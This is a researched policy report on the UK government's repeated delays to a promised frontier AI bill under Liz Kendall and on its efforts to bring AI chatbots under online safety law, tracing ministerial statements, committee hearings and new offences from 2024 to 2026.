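# Liz Kendall and the UK's delayed frontier AI bill

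## What did Labour promise, and why was there no bill by September 2025?

In December 2026 the United Kingdom still had no law written for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. The Labour Party promised such a law, the frontier AI bill, before it won the general election of July 2024, but no minister has introduced it. Liz Kendall, the minister responsible from 5 September 2025, left government on 20 July 2026, as Young (2026) reported in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished her Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in the same shake-up. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come before a national law, and the government has set no timetable for a national law, according to Business Quarter's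 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### The promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto had one sentence on the safety of AI models, and Computer Weekly printed it in full. In it, Labour promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos of real people.

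A deepfake ban is much simpler to legislate than binding rules for AI developers. The ban makes it a criminal offence to create the image, and a government can add it to almost any suitable bill already going through Parliament. Parliament did later pass such offences. Rules for developers have to set out which models count as the most powerful, what their makers must do, which public body checks, and what happens to a company that refuses. Labour's manifesto settled none of this.

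Peter Kyle, who spoke for Labour on technology before the election and ran DSIT after it, had gone a little further. He complained that only a voluntary code governed frontier AI, and said Labour would "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data". Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* places these remarks at London Tech Week in June 2024. The day after the election, the newsletter Transformer expected a law resembling a formal version of what the companies had already agreed to do.

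Those agreements came out of two international summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, where leading developers made voluntary commitments on safety. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) deals with the companies day to day and tests frontier models for serious risks. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, for which Burnham has since given Sunak credit, according to the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI was part of DSIT until July 2026, when responsibility for it moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. No Act of Parliament gives AISI duties or powers, so it relies on developers to let it examine their models. Putting it on a "statutory footing" would mean writing its job, and any powers that go with it, into law.

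Ofcom, the communications regulator, has statutory powers, but its remit covers online platforms, broadcasters and telecoms companies, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025). It enforces the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that requires online services to act against illegal content and content harmful to children. That law applies to services people use and was never meant to cover a company training a model it has not yet released. The frontier AI bill was supposed to cover that earlier stage.

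### The King's Speech and Kyle's statement

A British government bill usually starts in a department, which works out the policy and often consults the public. Government lawyers then draft the text, ministers collectively agree to give it parliamentary time, and one of them introduces it in the Commons or the Lords. Both Houses must pass it before it becomes an Act. Parliamentary time is scarce, and the government sets out how it plans to use it in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the opening of each session. The speech lists the bills ministers plan to introduce. They can also introduce a bill that wasn't in the speech, but inclusion is a fair sign that they have decided to go ahead.

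On 17 July 2024 the King told Parliament that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful AI models, but the speech named no bill for this. The official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the names of planned bills in square brackets after the passages that announce them. The sentence just before the one on AI, about workers' rights, ends with "[Employment Rights Bill]", but no bill name follows the AI sentence. The government's briefing notes listed no AI bill either, which the law firm Taylor Wessing found odd in *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024). Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 new bills in the programme, none of them specifically on AI.

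Within two weeks of the election, the pledge had softened from "introducing" regulation to seeking to establish the right legislation. The change may not mean much, since the new government had had only twelve days to prepare its programme and could hardly list a bill it had not drafted. But the new wording also set no date, and ministers used that to delay.

Kyle's own language was firmer nine days later. In a written statement on 26 July, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024), he told MPs that the legislation "will place the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing", using AISI's name at the time, and would give it a permanent remit. The "highly targeted" proposals would create no new rules for people and businesses that use AI. They would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models, "with a focus on the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". A consultation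 would follow "shortly".

This is the fullest description of the bill that Kyle gave Parliament that summer. It takes up the last four paragraphs of a statement mostly about a plan to speed the growth and adoption of AI, which the tech entrepreneur Matt Clifford would draw up. Kyle also presented regulation as good for growth, saying the law would end uncertainty for developers and raise business confidence. He did not mention the safety data he had wanted the labs to release.

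### What the first bill was supposed to contain

Ministers kept describing the bill in similar terms for six months. Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, told MPs on 14 October 2024 that it would build on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul and strengthen AISI's role. She also promised a full public consultation, again "shortly", in the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). None of these statements included a specific duty for companies.

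The bill's details came from the Guardian, which got them from people in the Labour Party, and from other outlets that repeated its report. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that the bill would have obliged companies to provide their models to AISI for testing. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* also describes a requirement to submit large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to the institute.

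That bill would have been short, but it would have greatly changed AISI's access to models. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether AISI sees a model and can set how long before release and how much access it gets. A legal duty would make refusal unlawful. The reported duty to hand over models also differs from the duty to release safety data that Kyle had talked about at London Tech Week. Safety data comes from tests the company has chosen and run itself, whereas access to the model lets somebody else choose the tests. Perhaps the bill would have required both.

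Computing's account mentions no penalty for refusing and no rule for deciding which models the duty would cover. It describes AISI as vetting new models, but it is unclear whether a bad result could have stopped a release. Without a published text, nobody outside government can say whether ministers wanted AISI only to inspect models or also to license them.

### From Christmas 2024 to summer 2025

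The bill first missed an informal deadline. City AM, citing three Labour sources, reported that it had been due before Christmas 2024. Neither the bill nor a consultation had appeared by then, though ministers gave no sign of a change of plan. On 15 January 2025, DSIT repeated in a written answer on the UK Parliament's website (2025) that it intended to bring in "new, binding requirements" on the handful of companies and to make AISI permanent. The same month, the government replied to a report from the Commons science and technology committee. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and repeated that it would shortly publish a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

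In February 2025, the Guardian's sources said the bill would not appear before the summer. According to them, ministers did not want a law that might provoke the Trump administration, which had taken office in January, or put off American technology firms. In March, the law firm Lewis Silkin summarised the reports in *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) and gave the timing as summer 2025 "if at all".

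The evidence for this explanation comes from anonymous sources who did not quite agree. Computing reports that one senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another said that a bill had been ready before Christmas and that ministers held it back for fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies. If the first source was right, the American reaction may have been a convenient excuse for not having finished the work. Both accounts could be true if they describe different stages of a draft.

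The events of that month fit the American explanation but don't prove it. At the AI summit in Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", as TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* recounts, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. But the Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had refused for apparently contrary reasons. A British government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain had not signed because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

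On 14 February, days after the summit, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected work on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told the Commons that these had always been the team's priorities (Hansard, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The new name did not change AISI's legal position. TechRepublic reported that Onwurah worried the missing bill had to do with criticism from Vance and Elon Musk.

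### A bigger bill, in a later session

By June 2025 the plan had changed again. This time Kyle spoke on the record, telling the Guardian that the government would bring in a "comprehensive" AI bill, covering both safety and copyright, in the next session of Parliament. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* put the delay at a year or more. Only unnamed sources gave a date for the next King's Speech, which they thought could come in May 2026. In July Lewis Silkin told clients, in *AI regulation update* (2025), not to expect any UK legislation on AI soon.

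Copyright had by then become the most prominent AI dispute in British politics. The government had consulted on letting AI companies train their models on copyrighted works, and newspapers, publishers and the creative industries were campaigning against the idea. Covering both subjects in one law made some sense, since many of the same companies were involved in both. But Kyle had described the frontier AI bill as highly targeted, with duties for only a few developers, and it now had to wait for a settlement between technology companies and the industries that depend on copyright.

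A Commons exchange on 25 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), suggests how far discussion of AI legislation had drifted from safety. The Conservative MP John Whittingdale asked when the government would bring forward its proposals on AI. Chris Bryant, a DSIT minister, replied that MPs would get them "as soon as we have legislative proposals on AI", confirming that the government had nothing ready to introduce. Whittingdale's follow-up was entirely about licensing creative works. Only Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, raised safety, asking about an international agency based in Britain and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Bryant said the government was considering it.

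The government had not published its promised consultation either. On 21 July 2025, almost a year after Kyle had said it would come shortly, a minister told the Lords that it was "in the process of being developed", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. A consultation commits a government to very little, so ministers could have published one without a finished draft of the bill, or while they waited to see what Washington would tolerate. Their failure to do so in fourteen months suggests that they had not agreed on what to propose, or did not want the argument that a proposal would start.

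Keir Starmer, the prime minister, moved Kyle to the business department on 5 September 2025 and gave DSIT to Kendall. Within days, the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney used a PoliticsHome article, *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025), to urge the new minister to act. Olney had earlier asked the department in a written question when it planned to publish a consultation on frontier AI. In its reply, the department referred to working with regulators and to "fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI", but gave no date.

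## What did Kendall say about whether and when the bill would come?

Kendall neither promised the frontier AI bill nor formally withdrew it when she spoke in the Commons and before parliamentary select committees. She talked instead about acting on particular harms, and by March 2026 she was describing that as the government's approach.

### The first three months

On 7 July 2025, two months before Kendall took office, Feryal Clark told MPs that the government planned to publish a consultation on AI legislation "later this year", according to Hansard. That gave Kendall until the end of December to publish it on schedule.

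MPs first asked her about the bill on 10 September, five days after her appointment (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025). Susan Murray, a Liberal Democrat, said Kyle had warned that losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) would be catastrophic, yet had failed to deliver a law. She asked whether Kendall would deliver one. Kendall replied that it was "early days in this job", that she was listening to everyone involved, and that she would take action wherever it was required. A minister in her first week could hardly have said much more, but Kendall was treating the need for action as an open question when Labour had already decided in its manifesto that action was required.

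On 12 November Kendall opened topical questions, the part of a department's regular Commons session in which MPs can raise any subject in its brief, with a list of new legislation. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, she named a cyber-security bill and an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill against the use of AI to depict child abuse. Nobody asked about frontier AI. The same day her junior minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer, printed in Hansard, that AI was "already regulated" and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, for example, a financial regulator would oversee a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, but the company that built the underlying model would have no obligations to that regulator. Narayan didn't mention Kyle's bill, but because he said "most" AI systems, his answer was compatible with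 it and with separate rules for frontier developers.

Five days later a minister told the Lords that the government did not speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions and could not confirm the timing "of any such Bill". According to Westminster Brief's transcript, the minister promised only to keep Parliament updated on the timings of "any consultations". With six weeks of the year left, the government's answer no longer included Clark's date.

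### A yes-or-no question

Kendall was first questioned in full on 3 December 2025, by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which Chi Onwurah chairs. The transcript, *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025), begins with her three priorities. The first was growth, which she called her "overwhelming focus". The second was using digital technology and AI to reform public services, and the third was keeping children safe online and giving people the skills for a changing job market. Onwurah asked how this differed from Kyle's programme. Kendall said the two were "completely in alignment", and that she brought a determination to get more women into science and technology. So she did not present herself as changing the policy on frontier AI, or on anything else.

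The bill came up at question 81 of 83, after the hearing had run past its planned finish. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, had just asked about AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as they should. The department planned to launch a fund for that market in the spring. Onwurah then asked whether there would be an AI bill before the assurance was in place, "yes or no?" Kendall answered that it was "not just an AI Bill". She said the government would need measures on growth and regulatory issues, and would take any necessary to protect children online. She was thinking more about "specific areas" where the government might have to act than about "a big all-encompassing Bill".

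"That sounds like a no," said Onwurah, and called the next MP.

Onwurah's reading was reasonable, but Kendall had rejected something broader than Labour's manifesto had promised. The promised law would cover perhaps half a dozen developers and would itself be action in a specific area, so Kendall's answer left open whether she would introduce it.

More charitably, Kendall may have had in mind Kyle's latest version, the "comprehensive" bill on safety and copyright. Splitting it up again could have brought back the narrow bill. But the areas she listed were growth, regulation and children, and she did not mention the companies that build the most powerful models. No MP followed up on this, though Onwurah said at the end that the committee would want Kendall to write to it about the future legislative programme.

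The department's written answers over the next few weeks, recorded in Hansard, added little. On 18 December Narayan wrote that the government would act where existing laws were "not enough to ensure safe use" and was exploring whether additional protections were needed. In January an MP asked what progress the department had made on an AI bill and what its timetable was. Narayan replied on 19 January, repeating the November statement about not speculating ahead of future sessions.

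### Case by case

Kendall stated her position most clearly on 3 March 2026, before the Lords Science and Technology Committee. She again put growth first. The committee raised AI governance last, when she was about to leave, and she began her answer by praising AISI and its work with companies to find and reduce risks. The transcript is *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

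Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a member of the committee, recalled that the government had once said it would put AISI on a statutory footing. She asked whether it still intended to do so and whether regulation of the frontier sector would become statutory. If not, she asked what AISI could do to stop something "really dangerous" from spreading.

Emran Mian, the department's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), answered first. He said AISI was relying on collaboration with the companies, before and after they released models, and that this had been very successful so far. The companies, he said, responded well to its experts' findings and strengthened their models' safeguards. Much of this had to happen in private because it involved classified or commercially sensitive material. He added that the government would keep checking whether its existing regulatory frameworks needed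 strengthening, and that it already had a cyber-security bill before Parliament. Mian did not name any power to stop a dangerous model, which Jones had asked about in the second half of his question.

Kendall then turned to chatbots and children, and the laws she was preparing on them. Jones pressed her again, asking whether the government planned to go case by case, without an overall statutory responsibility. Kendall said "Yes", explaining that the government was "definitely looking at individual cases" in which it could see AI causing problems, and added, "That is our approach."

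This went further than her answer in December. Jones had asked about the narrow promise, so Kendall could not have been thinking only of Kyle's bigger bill. She did not say the government had abandoned the statutory footing Kyle announced in July 2024, but she accepted a description of the policy that excluded it.

Kendall also differed from Kyle on when to legislate. He had wanted a law aimed at future systems, which means setting duties before anyone has been hurt, while she wanted to see the problem first. Waiting has practical advantages, because ministers can define a known harm precisely, point to its victims and add the offence to a bill already going through Parliament, as Kendall's ministers were doing. It works much less well against the risks that AISI exists to study, such as a model that gives serious help with a cyber-attack, because the first clear case could be a disaster.

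Lord Duncan of Springbank said that most AI companies were foreign, so Britain's leverage depended on how firm it was prepared to be, and he asked what Kendall would do if the United States pushed back. She said she did not believe in "a blanket approach" and wanted to be specific about harms, especially where they were against British law. Her example was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over which she had backed Ofcom to use its full powers. It showed that she would confront an American company for breaking an existing British law. She did not say whether fear of the US reaction was keeping her from proposing a new one, as Labour sources had said when explaining the delay in early 2025.

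Two weeks later, on 18 March, she complained to MPs that legislation was too slow. She said the Online Safety Act had taken eight years to come in and was still not fully in force, whereas MPs discuss a Finance Bill every year. "We need to move faster," she told them, according to Westminster Brief's transcript, adding that she was always prepared to take further action when it was needed. No one applied the point to frontier AI. Kendall presumably meant that Parliament should legislate faster, but if a law takes that long, a government that waits for visible harm before starting on one will be very late.

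The same day, Kendall reported on copyright, the other half of Kyle's comprehensive bill. After considering the responses to its consultation, the government "no longer" had a preferred option, and it would do more work on labelling AI-generated content, transparency and other questions. That half of the bill therefore had no settled policy two months before the King's Speech.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

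Kyle had promised the comprehensive bill for the parliamentary session that opened on 13 May 2026, but the King's Speech included no AI bill of any kind. Lawyers and policy analysts noticed the omission at once. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, contrasted it with the manifesto and the more tentative wording of the 2024 speech, and noted that the government had spread its digital policy across many bills.

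AI did appear in the Regulating for Growth Bill, which Lewis Silkin (2026) described as creating "sandboxing powers" across the economy. A regulatory sandbox lets a business try a new product in real conditions under controlled terms. That could help a company whose AI product fits badly into existing rules, but it has little to do with making frontier developers submit their models to outside tests.

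For six months ministers had met questions about the bill by declining to speculate on future sessions, but that answer no longer worked once the government had published its programme for the session. A week later, on 20 May, Kendall and her ministers took questions in the Commons. One MP asked Narayan whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient, given warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, since even Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, was calling for mandatory vetting of models before release. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked more bluntly, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?"

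Narayan answered all three MPs, according to Westminster Brief. He told the first about rules at the point of use, new powers over chatbots and the work of AISI. He told Dodds there were "ongoing conversations on further policy". He told the Liberal Democrat that the government had a very clear strategy, its AI opportunities action plan, and had delivered 75% of it. He did not mention a bill, or say why the King's Speech did not include one.

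Kendall spoke later in the session, and came closest to giving a reason when the Conservative technology spokesperson asked her to rule out aligning with EU technology rules, including the AI Act. The Act is the EU's general law on AI, and it covers many other businesses as well as developers of the most capable models. Kendall did not explicitly rule out alignment. According to Westminster Brief, she said Britain would continue its "pragmatic, not dogmatic, approach to regulation" because it was second in the western world in AI and she wanted to keep those benefits for growth and jobs. This suggests that she saw light regulation as part of Britain's appeal to AI companies. But she was answering a question about EU rules, and a law for a handful of developers would have been far narrower than the AI Act.

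### Her last weeks in office

Nobody raised the frontier bill in the topical questions of 1 July, which Westminster Brief also transcribes, or when Kendall returned to Onwurah's committee a week later.

At that hearing, on 8 July, Onwurah invited her to name her most significant achievements. Kendall chose three:

- support for British AI companies, including a £500 million sovereign AI fund and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware;
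- the ban on social media companies providing services to under-16s, which she still had to put into law;
- her work for women in science and technology, with a taskforce and a charter of minimum standards on matters such as maternity pay for researchers.

Neither Kendall nor any of the MPs raised the frontier bill in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), a transcript of 105 questions over about two hours. MPs pressed Kendall and Mian on physics funding, misinformation, drug prices, stolen phones, the switch-off of old mobile networks and data centres. Kendall returned to the slowness of Parliament, calling the eight years of the Online Safety Act "just not good enough" and saying she was prepared to look at anything that would keep the law more up to date. Onwurah, who had pushed for a yes or no in December,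 didn't ask whether that included frontier AI. It is unsurprising that a minister listing her successes left the bill out, but harder to explain why the committee did, since its job was to hold her department to the government's promises and the King's Speech had omitted the bill only eight weeks earlier.

Kendall left government on 20 July, as Young reported in Business Matters. The magazine also reported that Burnham had sacked Kyle as business secretary, so both cabinet ministers who had been responsible for the bill left in the same reshuffle. DSIT was abolished, and no single department took over its whole brief. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government, under a prime minister whose stated priorities were the cost of living, devolution and social care. *House of Lords questions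 Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that peers used an urgent question two days after the reshuffle to press the new administration on its plans for AI and science.

### The essay of November 2026

Kendall set out her views at greater length as a backbencher, in an essay published on her Substack newsletter on 30 November 2026, the day Burnham spoke to MPs about AI. In *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), she argued that AI should be at the centre of the government's ten-year plan. She wrote that some experts expected that, within a few years, AI systems would be able to improve themselves repeatedly, and that the time to prepare was running out. She wanted the government to commit to the principle that humans would ultimately be in control of AI.

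She then said the principle would require more transparency about models, especially the most powerful; independent verification of companies' safety claims; mitigations where safety was compromised; and openness about serious incidents. This went further than anything she had told the two select committees as a minister. In March she had wanted to look at individual cases that were already causing problems, but now she was proposing general requirements for frontier developers, citing a danger that had not yet arrived.

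Kendall had moved much less on legislation. She argued that the most powerful models were American and Chinese, and that trying to deal with the most serious risks through regulation and legislation "in this country alone will not work". If AI was going to kill people, she said, it could do so just as easily from abroad, so Britain should use the standing that AISI gave it to build consensus with its allies. In office she had defended case-by-case action mainly by pointing to specific harms and to growth, and she had not used this argument in her answers to Onwurah or Jones. Both positions mean no British frontier bill for now. Read strictly, her statement rejects a national law only as a complete answer to the most serious risks. Someone could agree with it and still want a law as a first step, though Kendall did not ask for one.

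Kendall's proposal for independent verification was incomplete. AISI was already examining models with the companies' consent, as Mian had told the Lords, so if she meant more voluntary checks, she was endorsing current practice. Checks that a company could not refuse would require a legal power, and she did not say who would hold it or under what law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published less than two weeks earlier, on 18 November, had listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of statutory powers for access to models as separate gaps in Britain's arrangements.

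Her position was by then close to the prime minister's. Khan (2026) reports in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham's principles included human control, transparency and independent verification, and that he too made no commitment to new laws. Kendall's complaint was mostly about urgency. She supported Burnham's plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker agreement on AI, but said significant progress could not wait until November 2027. She also wrote that AI had not so far been a top priority for the government, a criticism that includes the ten months when she was the minister in charge of AI.

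## What did Kendall do about chatbots?

Kendall was more willing to legislate on chatbots than on any other part of AI. When she took office, the Online Safety Act did not cover all of them. By the time she left, ministers had the power to extend it to the rest but had not yet used it.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Online Safety Act does not treat chatbots as a category. Its main duties fall on search services and on user-to-user services, where people can come across what others have posted. Three chatbots that seem much alike to a child can therefore have quite different legal positions:

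- A chatbot that searches the live web to answer questions counts as a search service. Its provider must act against illegal content and content harmful to children.
- A chatbot app that lets people share content with one another counts as a user-to-user service, and its provider has similar duties.
- A companion chatbot that only talks privately with one person, without searching the web, is neither. If it coaches a teenager in extreme dieting, its provider has broken no duty under the Act and Ofcom has nothing to enforce.

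Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) sets out these tests and adds that, as an exception, the Act covers a private companion chatbot if it generates pornography.

The gap exists because the Act was designed before ChatGPT. In the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), Sir Jeremy Wright recalled that the Act grew out of a white paper on online harms, which the government produced while he was culture secretary in 2018 and 2019. The worry then was what people posted on social media and what search engines led them to. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the bill was already before Parliament. The law was built around what users share and find, so it had no obvious place for text that a company's own system writes for a single reader.

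The Act covers most of the chatbots that children use most, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the response to a consultation that Kendall ran. But the private companion chatbots outside it are the ones a child is most likely to treat as a friend. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) finds that eight in 10 children and two thirds of adults use chatbots, and that both groups turn to them for companionship.

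### How ministers came to admit the gap

On 12 November 2025 an MP told the Commons that chatbots were prompting young people to harm themselves and asked what ministers could do. Narayan replied that chatbots with live search or user-to-user features were covered and that Kendall had commissioned work on any gaps.

Onwurah's committee had heard conflicting evidence from ministers and Ofcom on whether the Act covered generative AI, and the government had rejected its call to legislate. She wanted a clearer answer on when the Act applied to a chatbot's advice, but Narayan repeated the two categories. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson said these categories left out one-to-one chatbots, where some of the worst harms occurred. Narayan promised to work with Ofcom and report back, according to Westminster Brief.

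Kendall conceded the point three weeks later, at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing on 3 December. She had asked officials whether the Act covered all AI chatbots, and understood that it did not. "If that requires legislation, then that is what we will do," she said. She also said she would ask Ofcom to set out what it expected of the chatbots already covered, would hold an event with the children's charity NSPCC, and would run a campaign in Yorkshire and the Midlands encouraging parents to talk to their children about online risks.

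This was a much firmer commitment than the one she gave on an AI bill later in the same hearing. She was also less inclined to wait for proof when children were concerned. Asked about social media and children's mental health, she said a perfect randomised trial would take more than three years and that she wanted to move quickly if she had to.

### Grok and the limits of Ofcom's reach

The Grok affair of January 2026 showed the extent and limits of Ofcom's powers. People had been using Grok on Elon Musk's social network X to make sexualised edits of images, causing a public outcry. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, each announced an investigation into X, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. But Ofcom could not investigate xAI, the company that provided the tool.

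X is a user-to-user service, so the Act applied to what people posted there. A company that breaks its duties under the Act risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In serious cases Ofcom can also ask a court to have a service blocked in Britain. Kendall backed Ofcom to use these powers in full. They were a real threat to X but would have been no use against a private image tool whose users kept the results to themselves.

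### The deepfake and nudification offences

The second half of Labour's manifesto pledge, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, was not yet in force at the time of the outcry. On 6 February 2026, it became a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) traces the plan to early 2025, well before Kendall's appointment, and notes that the original proposals made individuals criminally responsible but did not outlaw the AI models that made the images.

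The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, also targets the tools used to make abusive images. Osborne Clarke describes two new sets of offences, which apply to both companies and individuals. One covers generators of fake intimate images, including "nudification" apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a nude. The other covers generators of child sexual abuse images, and carries up to five years in prison in England and Wales under Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. According to the government's factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), this second set is aimed at AI models optimised to produce abuse material, which were not illegal before. As of August 2026, ministers had not brought the child abuse offences into force.

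The same Act requires platforms to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. It also makes creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, so services must prevent such images from appearing as well as remove them.

### Two bills for two kinds of harm

By March 2026 Kendall was trying to regulate chatbots through two bills already before Parliament. An amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill covered illegal content for users of any age. Powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill applied to children and would let ministers restrict even legal things, such as a feature designed to keep a child talking.

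The first route became section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It lets the minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit priority offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if that is only a small part of the service, so a private companion chatbot qualifies. The regulations can give providers of AI services the same duties on illegal content as a social network or search engine, and let Ofcom demand information and impose fines. They can also apply to companies based abroad.

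Section 248 came into force on 29 April, but it imposes no duties on chatbots until ministers make the regulations. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots that day as "set to be brought into scope". The Act requires the minister to report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026, unless draft regulations appear first. In July the government was still promising to close the loophole "swiftly".

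The power is also limited to illegal content. For children, the Online Safety Act's duties on search and user-to-user services also cover legal material, such as instructions for eating disorders. Regulations under section 248 could require the provider of a private companion chatbot to act against illegal content, but the coaching in extreme dieting would probably remain outside the rules.

The House of Lords wanted something tougher. On 18 March, the day Kendall complained to MPs that legislation was too slow, peers voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. There is a reasonable case for that choice, because the Online Safety Act makes companies assess and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and lets a regulator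 deal with failures that fall well short of a crime. But an offence could have applied as soon as ministers brought it into force, without a new set of duties being written first. Osborne Clarke's summary of the final Act lists no chatbot offence, and concludes that it "only lays the groundwork" for regulating chatbots through the Online Safety Act.

### What the consultation led to

Kendall opened the consultation on 2 March. Her written statement, published as UK Parliament's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), said it would run for three months and that ministers were seeking the powers now so that they could act quickly on the results. The next day she told the Lords Science and Technology Committee that she believed it was the world's "most comprehensive and ambitious" consultation on the subject. Starmer had announced the plan on 16 February. According to the government's consultation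 page, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), it was meant to avoid waiting for a new Act after the consultation.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law on the same day as the Crime and Policing Act, lets ministers require online services to block children entirely or from particular features. Osborne Clarke points out that the minister "must" use these powers after the consultation, as the minister considers appropriate, whereas ordinary powers are worded with "may". Parliament attached no such obligation to section 248, apart from the progress report.

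More than 116,000 people responded, and on 15 June Kendall announced the first results. These included the ban on social media for under-16s and a ban on under-18s using chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content. Other chatbots would have to withhold sexual role-play from children.

The full response was published in July. In its foreword, Kendall called keeping children safe online "my top priority", a description she had given to growth in December and again in March. The response added compulsory breaks for under-18s using chatbots, with an expert panel to advise on their length and frequency. Its plans for harmful mental health advice were vaguer. The government would work with regulators and might ban children from some chatbots if nothing else worked.

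None of this took effect while Kendall was in office. The first regulations, due by the end of 2026, were to cover social media. The rest were to follow within a year of the response, so the chatbot rules could arrive as late as July 2027.

### Objections

The technology industry thought the plans too broad. The trade body techUK accepted that the concerns about chatbots were real but wanted new duties to apply only to companion services, with an express exemption for AI features built into other products. It argued in *Children Online* that treating the two alike would "produce worse outcomes for children, not better". The government conceded part of this, saying it would exempt chatbots typically used in business or customer service, but it did not confine the rules to companions. It left the detailed definitions to the regulations. Rules limited to companions would miss general-purpose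 assistants, in which a child can confide just as easily.

Others had asked for more than breaks. In the consultation, 80% of those who answered the full survey saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists warned about systems that appear emotionally responsive. Breaks limit how long a child talks to such a chatbot at a stretch, but they don't stop it from mimicking friendship when the child returns. The government replied that human-like personas can be useful in supervised settings, such as practising a foreign language. It said it wanted children to keep the benefits of AI, but reserved the right to do more.

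The proposals on mental health have a similar weakness. The medicines regulator can act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a condition. A companion chatbot that makes no such claim may well fall outside that remit, even if it regularly discusses a teenager's depression with them. The government promised only to assess how well the system works.

Kendall's plan relied on Ofcom, whose results on social media were disappointing. The chair of the Lords committee hearing on 3 November 2026 cited an Ofcom report that had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties began. Kendall's department had promised Ofcom the funding it needed and asked it to publish an update on enforcement. Her successor on online safety, Lisa Nandy, conceded in September that there was "really a problem" with Ofcom's ability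 to enforce the rules, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules*.

### After Kendall

Nandy, who became secretary of state for digital, culture, media and sport, kept the plan for children. In a fact sheet updated on 18 September, her department still promised the first regulations by the end of the year and changes in spring 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New rules to protect children online* (2026) also kept the compulsory breaks from chatbots.

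Her own new commitment, made to MPs on 8 September, was that the government would legislate to make major technology companies build protections for children into phones and tablets. She said that voluntary proposals from Apple and Google to stop children sharing nude images did not go far enough. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records her saying that she was "not prepared to give them the benefit of the doubt". Ministers had not taken that position with frontier AI developers, whose voluntary cooperation they continued to praise.

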